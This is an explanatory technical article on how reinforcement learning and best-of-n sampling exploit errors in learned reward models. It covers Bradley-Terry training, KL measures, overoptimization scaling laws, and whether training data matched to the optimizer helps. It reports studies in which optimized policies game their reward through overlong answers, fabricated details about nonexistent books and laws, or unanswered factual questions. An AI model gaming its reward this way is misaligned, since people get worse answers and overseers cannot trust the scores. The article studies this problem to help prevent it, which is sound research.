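# Matching reward model training data to the optimizer that will exploit it

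## What is a reward model, and how does an optimizer exploit it?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how much people would like the response. It is the central component of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models on human judgments of their output. Developers use RLHF when people can tell which of two answers is better but nobody can write a formula for a good answer. An optimizer is any procedure that searches for responses the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model is trained on a limited set of human comparisons, it also gives some poor responses high scores, and a thorough search finds them.

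A policy is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The base policy is the policy before any optimization against the reward model. It is usually a pretrained model that developers have fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations.

### From a comparison to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses a real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change, and advised the user to check a current source. The person comparing the two answers chose GPT-4's. The dataset keeps the prompt, the preferred response and the other response.

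The preferred answer here is more accurate, but it is also much longer and more hedged, and a single comparison does not show which of these properties led to the preference. A pair is on-policy when both responses come from the policy being optimized. If a reward model trained on this pair is used to optimize a third model, the pair is off-policy because neither response came from that model.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a new one that produces a single score r(x, y) for prompt x and response y. They connect scores to choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

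P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of judges would choose Ramaphosa. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and equal scores give 50%. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person really made:

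loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, other)).

With a score difference of 1, the loss is 0.31. If the person had picked Zuma, it would have been 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which raises the scores of preferred responses and lowers the scores of the others.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and adding ten points to every response's score changes nothing. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), an early OpenAI study, shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero. A more serious limitation is that the loss involves only the responses in the dataset, so the score of any other response is an extrapolation.

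### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest optimizer, best-of-n sampling, draws n responses from the base policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. It doesn't change the policy's weights, and its computation happens when a user asks a question. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) used it with n up to 64 on a version of GPT-3 that answered questions with the help of a text-based web browser, and called it rejection sampling. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reserves that name for a longer procedure that also fine-tunes the model on the winning responses.

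Although the weights stay fixed, best-of-n produces responses with new frequencies, so it amounts to a new policy. The usual measure of how far it has moved is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the base policy: take the responses of the new policy, ask how many times more likely each one is than it was under the base policy, and average the logarithms of those ratios. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the standard value is

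KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Let u be the share of the base policy's responses that score below a given response. For that response to win best-of-n selection, the other n − 1 draws must all score below it, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n draws could be the winner, so selection makes the response n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it is under the base policy. The logarithm of this factor, averaged over winners, is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the total is log n − (n − 1)/n.

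For n = 64, log n is 4.16 and (n − 1)/n is 0.98, so the difference is about 3.2 nats. Each further doubling of n adds roughly 0.7 nats. The formula does not include the reward model, so the result is the same regardless of the reward model's quality.

The derivation assumes that no two draws coincide. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with only two equally likely outputs, where the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, however large n is. They also showed that if no single response has probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 64 and δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.01 nats. The error is negligible for paragraph-length answers but can be large for one-word answers.

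### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In RLHF the quantity to maximize is normally the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)],

averaged over responses from the policy π. The coefficient β sets the price of movement. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs from becoming too different from those in the reward model's training data. The second reason already contains the worry about mismatched data, and treats it by holding the policy back.

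The penalized objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof, which Lambert sets out in full, rewrites the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the best choice.

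The exponential makes this a strong optimizer when β is small. If two responses' scores differ by one point, the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other rise by a factor of about 7 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Best-of-64, by comparison, can make a response at most 64 times as likely as it was. An extra point of score gets the same multiplier whether it comes from real quality or from an error in the reward model.

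Computing π* directly is infeasible because Z(x) sums over all possible responses, so training approaches it in steps. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses from the current policy, compares each reward with a separate value network's prediction, and shifts probability toward responses whose rewards exceed the prediction, while limiting the size of each update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value network and compares each response's reward with the average reward for a group of responses to the same prompt.

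### Overoptimization, and how to measure it

Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward, the score being optimized, keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed this by training policies to summarize Reddit posts with progressively weaker KL penalties and having labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with human preferences.

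Length is the standard example of how this happens. In the same study, labellers edited summaries to improve them, and the researchers checked whether the reward model scored the improved version higher. The largest reward model favoured the improved version about as often as people did when the edit made the summary longer, but when the edit made it shorter, the model favoured it in fewer than two cases out of three, against about three out of four for people. An optimizer can exploit this bias just by writing more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the general mechanism. If longer answers are always better within the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the optimizer then produces answers so long that this is no longer true. The paper reports that very long answers were a real problem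 in related experiments, in cases where a short answer would have been preferable.

Overoptimization is different from ordinary overfitting. As Lambert points out in *Over Optimization*, an overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy gets better at earning proxy reward, even on new prompts. The problem is that the proxy reward doesn't fully capture what the policy is meant to do.

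Measuring the whole curve of true quality against optimization takes far more human labels than most researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. The policy generated 100,000 pairs of responses, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these comparisons, holding back a tenth for testing. They then optimized policies against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model. The gold reward first rose and then fell under both optimizers.

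The method has become routine. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) applies it to best-of-n with n from 1 to 405, or about 0 to 5 nats, and compares three reward models. The plain Bradley-Terry model gave its chosen responses the highest proxy scores, but those responses had the lowest gold scores.

A gold model is also learned and has its own biases. Gao and colleagues caution that their set-up doesn't capture any gap between what labellers choose and what people really want, and that errors shared by the gold and proxy models could make the results unrepresentative. Later experiments have added checks. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) averaged two gold models from different families and compared them with judges from a third family, which agreed with the gold verdict on 85% to 86% of test pairs.

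In their experiment, 41% to 66% of the proxy reward gained through RL was not matched by a gain in gold reward. Gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, which they attribute to the KL penalty. In one combination of policy and reward model, responses grew from 218 to 847 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Length accounted for about 30% of the unmatched proxy reward there, though that estimate is correlational. The gold models did not generally favor longer responses; in the training pairs, the shorter response won slightly more often.

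What an optimizer exploits depends on the base model of the reward model as well as on the training data. Two of their reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, were trained on the same pool of preference pairs and had nearly equal accuracy on held-out pairs. Policies optimized against the Qwen-based model invented details about nonexistent books, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of probes, up from 83% and 95% before RL. Policies optimized against the Llama-based model instead left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered.

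### Reward model data and policy data

Discussions of "on-policy data" often conflate the choice of responses that train the reward model with the choice of responses that update the policy. PPO updates the policy at every step on fresh samples from the policy itself, so its policy data are on-policy by construction. But the reward model that scores those samples may have been trained months earlier on another model's responses. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, make this explicit and classify such methods as offline because they collect no new human judgments during training. Their experiments, which favour on-policy sampling, concern the policy update.

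Most studies of direct preference optimization (DPO) concern it too. DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. It rearranges the exponential solution above to express the reward as β log[π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)], up to a constant that cancels within a pair, and puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. In theory the policy is also a reward model, so the two choices merge, but a later optimizer has no fixed scorer to exploit.

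*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), for instance, compared DPO on pairs from the policy itself with DPO on pairs from a much stronger model. The stronger model's pairs worked better for a lightly trained policy and worse for policies that had already had extensive instruction tuning. One existing reward model, ArmoRM, ranked the responses in both conditions. The comparison helps show which data to train a policy on, but not whether ArmoRM would have been harder to exploit if its own training data had come from those policies.

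It is an open question whether a reward model holds up better against an optimizer when its training data comes from that optimizer. An experiment could test this by training two reward models with the same architecture and the same number of labelled responses. One would train on responses from the base policy or some unrelated source, and the other on the optimizer's own output, meaning the winners of best-of-n or samples from the RL policy. The same optimizer would then run against each at the same strength, starting from the same base policy. The test is whether the matched reward model leads to higher gold reward, or lets optimization go further before gold reward stalls. Nakano and colleagues raised a version of the idea that matching helps in passing, as one possible reason why best-of-n had beaten RL against the same reward model.

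An optimizer's output depends on the reward model it optimizes against, so a developer needs a first reward model to generate the training data for the matched one. When the matched model replaces the first, the optimizer's output shifts again.

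## Does the same reward model fail differently under best-of-n and reinforcement learning?

The idea of matching a reward model's data to its optimizer began as an explanation for a gap between two results in the WebGPT project of 2021. Nakano and colleagues took a base policy that imitated people searching the web and writing answers, and optimized it against one reward model in two ways. At 175 billion parameters, their largest size, people preferred best-of-64 answers to the base policy's answers 68% of the time, but preferred answers from a policy trained with PPO to the base policy's only 58% of the time. These are gains of about 0.75 and 0.32 Bradley-Terry points, so with the same reward model, best-of-64 improved on the base policy by more than twice as much as PPO did.

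Applying best-of-n to the RL policy did little better than best-of-n alone. The researchers suspected this was because both methods optimize against the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimize, especially with RL. They also noted that RL makes a policy's outputs less varied, which leaves best-of-n with less to choose from.

### Four explanations for one gap

Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model mainly on answers from imitation policies and rejection sampling. They suggested that this may have made it more robust to rejection sampling than to RL. The hypothesis comes from that one remark, which they listed alongside three alternative explanations.

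The gap between 68% and 58% is not in itself evidence of overoptimization, because best-of-64 has two advantages over RL that would exist even if the reward model were perfect. It uses more computation, making sixty-four attempts at each question while the RL policy makes one. It also copes better with the unpredictability of the web, because its attempts visit many more sites and the reward model judges them afterwards, when it is clear which searches turned up something useful. The other possible explanation for the gap is tuning, since RL has many hyperparameters to set and rejection sampling has almost none. Tuning clearly mattered in this project, because adjusting the base policy's training length and sampling temperature closed much of the gap the team first saw between the base policy and RL.

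The training data does not let us separate these causes. The team collected about 21,500 comparisons, trained the final reward models on about 16,000 and kept the rest for evaluation. The answers came from models of several sizes, mostly the largest, trained with various combinations of methods and settings. The researchers call the sampling ad hoc. They had gathered many of the comparisons to evaluate models, for instance when choosing hyperparameters, and did not want to waste them. They did not train a second reward model on RL answers for comparison.

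The two optimizers also ran at different strengths. Best-of-64 moves about 3.2 nats from the base policy, while the team stopped the 175-billion-parameter RL run at about 12 nats per episode. A reward model might work at 3 nats and fail at 12 regardless of where its training data came from.

The team also trained a "validation" reward model on a separate split of the comparisons and used it to predict how people would rate best-of-n answers. They drew a pool of N answers, sorted them by the original reward model's score, and took a weighted average of the validation model's scores. The answer in position i from the bottom gets the weight C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This weight is the probability that the answer would be the best of n drawn at random from the pool. The predictions matched human preference well up to n = 64, though the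 researchers expected them to become too optimistic at larger n.

They found that the validation model was a good predictor except when RL had been used against a reward model. If RL had exploited errors peculiar to one split of the data, a model trained on the other split should have detected them. The exception therefore suggests that the two models shared some errors, as one would expect if neither had seen many RL answers. But the models also shared an architecture and a pool of labelers, and RL had moved the policy further. The exception is consistent with the hypothesis, but doesn't favor it over the simpler explanation that any reward model fails under enough optimization.

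### Two scaling laws

WebGPT gave one measurement per optimizer. A year later, Gao and colleagues measured whole curves, using their gold model in place of people. Their main policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. They set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all the PPO runs. They also shifted all scores so that the base policy averaged zero, which means gold reward measures improvement over that policy.

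They found that a different formula fitted each optimizer. In both formulas, d is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficients α and β have separate values for best-of-n and RL, and depend on the proxy's size and training data. The last three rows of the table follow from the formulas by calculus.

| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
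| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | about 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

If both curves peaked at 4 nats, best-of-n would be back at the base policy's level at 16 nats and RL at about 30.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that, if response quality is normally distributed, even a perfect judge choosing among n responses gains at most √(2 log n) standard deviations on average. The KL divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n, so the gain from perfect selection grows roughly in proportion to d, the square root of that divergence. This is where the square root in the fitted laws comes from. In those laws, αd represents the gain, and the β term represents the loss that grows as optimization continues.

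Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The RL law is less secure. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot hold for very small amounts of optimization, but the researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

The difference between the two formulas is also weaker evidence of different failure mechanisms than it seems, because the two curves are hard to tell apart in noisy data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) fitted the RL law to models trained with DPO and two related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of gold reward. That law had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, did about as well.

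Larger proxies had smaller β coefficients under both optimizers, while for RL the same α coefficient worked for all sizes. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. If they are right, matched training data should reduce β. They varied the amount of data and the size of the models, but not the source of the responses.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and scores for single prompts vary much less smoothly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a description of potholes, which the gold model mistakenly scored above the sponge, at 0.55.

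### Why RL spends more KL

RL needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach a given gold reward, and its gold reward also began to fall at a much higher KL. Best-of-n selects among the base policy's own samples, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO starts each update from the previous update's policy, so the changes accumulate. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

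Some of that movement may have nothing to do with reward. Suppose the base policy opens one answer in a hundred with a certain phrase, and training makes every answer open with it but changes nothing else. The KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats, which is more than the divergence of best-of-64. If the phrase affects neither the proxy score nor the gold score, the policy has moved far from the base policy without optimizing either one. Conversely, a well-aimed change can alter behavior greatly while adding little KL. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL gives clean trends for any one method but should not be used to compare methods.

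The RL objective itself does not require this extra KL. For any given KL, no policy earns more expected proxy reward than the exponential solution from the previous section, so a perfect RL optimizer would need no more KL than best-of-n to reach the same expected proxy reward. Without a KL penalty, little pushes PPO to keep KL low. When Gao and colleagues added a penalty, PPO reached higher proxy reward at the same KL, but gold reward at that KL did not measurably improve. The penalty acted like early stopping. They caution that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

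Distance also doesn't show where the reward model's errors are. Suppose 1% of the base policy's responses exploit a flaw that earns the top score. Best-of-64 will draw at least one of them, and return it, for about 47% of prompts. If only one response in a million exploits the flaw, this falls to about 0.006%. RL draws far more samples over a training run and can make a rare exploit more likely each time it occurs, so it may eventually reach the rare flaw. A policy can therefore do harm after moving a short distance if a flaw is common, or move far without harm if the reward model stays accurate in that direction. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes this point formally, with a counterexample showing that maximum distance alone cannot rank methods by their vulnerability.

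Proxy reward is a better common scale because both methods optimize it directly. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike. RL initially had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so it needed a higher proxy score to match best-of-n's gold reward. It then peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n. Best-of-n's advantage in WebGPT is therefore not a general rule, at least when a gold model judges the outputs and each method stops at its peak gold reward.

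### The source of Gao's comparisons

The implication for the hypothesis depends on which policy wrote the training responses. Gao and colleagues say that the gold model labeled pairs of responses from "the policy", but they don't name a checkpoint. The only initial policies they describe were fine-tuned on demonstrations, and no policy could have been optimized against a proxy reward model before the first one was trained. Rafailov and colleagues describe a standard procedure in which the pairs come from the fine-tuned model before RL. The responses therefore very probably came from the base policy, though this is an inference.

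On that reading, the training data were closer to best-of-n samples than to RL samples, as in WebGPT. Every best-of-n candidate comes from the distribution that supplied the training pairs, even if the highest-scoring of 60,000 draws is unusual. PPO's samples drift away from that distribution. If the hypothesis is right, the reward model should fail more under RL. RL's larger early gap between proxy and gold scores fits this prediction, but its higher peak does not.

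Neither observation tests matching, because WebGPT and Gao's study each used only one data source. The test outlined in the previous section, which trains one reward model per data source, would have to run under both optimizers. That gives four combinations, and each study covers two. If matching matters, reward models trained on RL samples should do better against RL than models trained on base-policy samples, and their advantage should shrink or reverse against best-of-n. Without the best-of-n runs, a gain under RL could mean that RL samples make better training data for any purpose.

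Gao and colleagues guessed that reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust, whatever combination of model size and data produced that loss. They found weak support for this under best-of-n at n = 1,000. The held-out pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, so accuracy on base-policy responses seems to help predict robustness to best-of-n. They did not report the same check for RL.

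They also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. If the smaller policy supplied the comparisons in both cases, which is unclear from the paper, this hints that a reward model can tolerate a change of policy.

### Evidence from newer models

The numbers from WebGPT and Gao's study are for GPT-3 models from 2021 and 2022. More recently, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that best-of-n is also vulnerable to reward hacking. They proved that, under certain conditions, true reward must rise and then fall for a broad class of methods that select among samples, including best-of-n. Wahi points out that the same analysis also allows true reward to improve steadily or decline immediately, and that a proxy that differs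 from true reward only by a constant does no harm.

The closest recent counterpart to Gao's study is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The training pairs came from a fixed reference policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the number of comparisons M ran from 600 to 300,000. Their theory limits the possible gain to

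σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of gold reward, K is the KL budget and p is the share of all responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. Two separate arguments produce the bound. When gold rewards are normally distributed, moving K nats can gain at most σ√(2K). And M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which a share p is relevant to the prompt, so the data cannot support a gain much larger than the best of 2pM draws. Beyond that point extra optimization has no information to work with.

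Aouad and colleagues then compared best-of-n with exponential tilting, which applies the exact solution of the penalized RL objective to a pool of 8,192 responses per prompt. As the number of comparisons M increased, peak gold reward followed √(log M) almost equally well under both methods, with R² of 0.992 for best-of-n and 0.991 for tilting in the smallest proxy. This growth is slow, since going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only a quarter.

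The result suggests that the RL objective need not make a reward model fail in a new way. But tilting only reweights responses that the reference policy has produced, and with 8,192 of them it can shift the distribution by at most log 8,192, or about 9 nats. The experiment doesn't test what worried Nakano's team about RL, which is that a trained policy may write answers the base policy would almost never write. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training to future work.

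Studies that do run PPO find that its results are harder to predict than those of best-of-n. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct after flipping different shares of the labels. Each model in turn served as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. They measured how much of the improvement from optimizing the gold model itself remained when they optimized a proxy instead. A proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set, had a rank correlation with this measure of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

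The test pairs on which accuracy best predicted the outcome also differed: for best-of-n, they were pairs of a middling preferred response and a worse one, while for PPO the preferred response was near the top and the other was middling. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO pushes the policy toward higher-quality responses, where the proxy then has to be accurate. This supports a version of matching in which the quality of the responses matters more than their origin.

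They found little benefit from building test sets with responses from the policy's own model. The correlation for best-of-n fell to 0.64. For PPO it was 0.65, slightly above the 0.61 for the original mixture of models but within the margin of error. These results are for test sets, and a source of responses that doesn't improve an evaluation could still be useful for training.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a sharper contrast between the optimizers. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the results. They then trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models. Those above a modest benchmark score all led to about the same performance, near the 60.3 of a comparable DPO model. The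 starting policy scored 54.1.

The exceptions were mismatched reward models. PPO performance dropped sharply when the reward model started from Llama Instruct instead of a Tulu model, even though both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base. It also dropped when the reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than the PPO prompts. For this reason, some of the top models on the benchmark worked poorly for PPO, while benchmark scores still tracked best-of-16 results.

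Nakano's remark would predict this pattern, in which a mismatch hurts RL and largely spares best-of-n. But the mismatch was in the reward model's starting weights and prompts, and nobody varied the source of the responses on its own. Best-of-16 is also a mild test, at about 1.8 nats of KL divergence. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each PPO run, so their scores do not show how far performance fell with further training.

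In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained policies with policy gradient, the family of RL methods that includes PPO, and tracked both proxy and ground-truth reward. Reward models that were accurate on responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, but inaccurate on the policy's own responses were poor for training and tended to cause reward hacking. Accuracy alone was not enough, because effective training also required the reward model to give the policy's responses clearly different scores. The finding links failure under RL to errors on the policy's own responses, as the hypothesis requires, but without a best-of-n comparison it doesn't show whether best-of-n would have been less affected.

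## Why would errors grow when the optimizer leaves the training data?

A reward model gives a response the same score, with the same error, no matter which policy wrote it. An optimizer changes only how often each response appears. Let e(x, y) be the proxy reward minus the gold reward for response y to prompt x. The average error under an optimized policy π is the sum of π(y|x) · e(x, y) over all responses. Multiplying and dividing each term by π_base(y|x) turns this into an average over the base policy's responses:

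average of e under π = average under π_base of [π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)] · e(x, y).

The fraction is the density ratio, which is how many times more likely the response is under the optimized policy than under the base policy. This step, called a change of measure, is exact. If the training responses came from the base policy, the error after optimization equals the error on the training distribution with each response weighted by its density ratio. The step requires only that the base policy can produce every response the optimized policy can. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that language models meet this condition because their output layer gives every string of tokens a positive probability. That probability may still be far too small for the string to appear in any dataset.

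The density ratio averages 1 over the base policy's responses because each policy's probabilities sum to 1. The average error under π is therefore the average error under the base policy plus the covariance between the density ratio and the error. So errors grow if the optimizer shifts probability toward responses that the reward model overrates, and it tends to do this because it selects for high proxy scores. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, half of any gain in proxy reward is error.

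This selection effect occurs even when the optimizer stays among responses much like the training data. Outside that data, the reward model's errors may also be larger, because it was trained on few examples of responses that the base policy rarely writes. Those can be the responses with the highest density ratios. Training data from the optimizer could supply the missing examples, but the optimizer would still select for any remaining errors.

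### Best-of-n has a cap and RL does not

Best-of-n makes a response at most n times as likely as it is under the base model, because a response can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. If draws never tie in score, the exact ratio is n·F^(n−1), where F is the share of base responses that score lower. The cap of n holds however bad the reward model is, so if its errors on base responses average 0.01 in size, they average at most 0.64 under best-of-64.

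For the exact solution of the KL-penalized RL objective, the ratio of the optimized policy's probability to the reference policy's is exp(r/β)/Z, which is limited only by the range of the reward scores. If the scores span 10 points and β = 0.1, the limit is e^100, or about 10^43, which is too large to matter in practice. PPO without a KL penalty doesn't have even that limit.

The two optimizers also use different information from the reward model. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change its choices. In the RL solution, that change is equivalent to dividing β by ten. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses the ranking property to extend the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. The proof replaces the scores with exponential random variables in the same order, which makes the divergence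 easy to compute and gives a bound that holds for any distribution of scores. The same method bounds the chi-squared divergence, the average squared distance of the density ratio from 1, at (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

### A rare flaw

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 base responses to a prompt have a certain flaw, and that the reward model wrongly scores these above all others. A test on 1,000 base responses would miss the flaw about 90% of the time. Best-of-64 returns a flawed response with probability 1 − 0.9999^64, or about 0.6%. With n = 60,000, the largest value in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the probability rises to about 99.8%.

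Now take a policy that gives flawed responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its KL divergence is

0.01 · log(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.036 nats.

Best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, five times that of the targeted policy, yet gives a flawed response only 0.02% of the time. To reach 1%, best-of-n needs n of about 101, which brings its divergence to 3.6 nats, a hundred times that of the targeted policy. Most of best-of-n's divergence comes from making all high-ranking responses more likely, whereas the targeted policy's comes only from making the flaw more likely.

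The table also includes a different measure of distance, the coverage coefficient. It is the average of the squared density ratio over base responses, which equals the chi-squared divergence plus one. For best-of-n, it is n²/(2n − 1) if no scores tie.

| Policy | KL (nats) | Coverage coefficient | Flawed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 0.19 | 1.3 | 0.02% |
| Targeted policy | 0.04 | 2.0 | 1% |
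| Best-of-64 | 3.2 | 32 | 0.6% |
| Best-of-60,000 | 10.0 | 30,000 | 99.8% |

The targeted policy is closer to the base policy than best-of-2 is when measured by KL, but farther away when measured by the coverage coefficient. The coefficient squares the probability ratio, which gives more weight to large increases in the probability of rare responses, where a reward model is least reliable. Like KL, the coefficient doesn't show where the errors are. Best-of-64, for example, has a much higher coefficient than the targeted policy but gives fewer flawed responses.

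Whether RL would reach something like the targeted policy depends on the size of the scoring error. Suppose all other responses have equal scores, and β = 0.1. If the flawed responses score 0.46 points higher, the exact RL solution produces them 1% of the time. This rises to 69% with a lead of 1 point and nearly 100% with a lead of 2. Best-of-64 produces them 0.6% of the time in all three cases. But with a stronger penalty of β = 0.5, a 1-point lead gives only 0.07% under RL, well below best-of-64. RL has no cap on how much it can amplify flawed responses, but a strong enough penalty can still make it safer than best-of-64.

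*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes an extreme case of this, in which a policy obtains a proxy reward of at least t with probability c/t, for a constant c. This adds about c to the average proxy reward. The KL cost is roughly (c/t) · log[(c/t)/q], where q is the base policy's probability of a reward that high. If q shrinks exponentially in t, the logarithm grows in proportion to t and the cost does not vanish. If q shrinks more slowly, as in a heavy-tailed distribution, the cost falls toward zero as t grows. The policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at almost no KL cost, while its gold reward is no better than the base policy's.

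"Catastrophic Goodhart" found little sign of heavy tails in practice. The scores that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B-chat looked approximately normal. The best token sequence from an adversarial search for high scores was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. The paper also proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, average quality can grow without limit as the KL penalty weakens. It says that independence probably fails for real reward models.

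If no error exceeds B in either direction, a small KL limits how much the average error can rise. A standard inequality that Mroueh also uses implies that a KL of K nats can raise it by at most B√(2K). This bound is 0.27B for the targeted policy, whose true increase is at most 0.02B.

### Low average error, high regret

Theorems about regret quantify the effect of coverage. Regret is the gold reward of a good comparison policy minus the optimizer's gold reward. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on base responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error under any policy is at most ε times the square root of the coverage coefficient. This square root is 5.7 for best-of-64 and close to √(n/2) for larger n.

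Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the regret of best-of-n by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly as 1/n, because more draws are more likely to include a good response, while the second grows as √n · ε, because more draws are also more likely to include a response that the reward model scores with a serious error. They also constructed cases in which regret grows at that rate, up to logarithmic factors, so a better proof could not remove the second term.

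A more general result covers any method that relies on an imperfect reward model and samples from the base policy. In some cases, such a method's regret is at least ¼ · √C · ε, where C is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy and ε is the reward model's typical error on base responses. If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and C is 2,500, regret can be 0.125, more than twelve times ε. A low error on the training distribution therefore doesn't guarantee low regret. These are worst cases, built by placing the errors where they do the most harm, and they don't show how real reward models behave.

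Huang and colleagues reduced the exposure without new training data by replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty. The density ratio of the best policy then grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the ratio can reach about 10, compared with e^10, or about 22,000, under a KL penalty. They proved this method attains the best possible regret up to a constant factor, provided β is set well.

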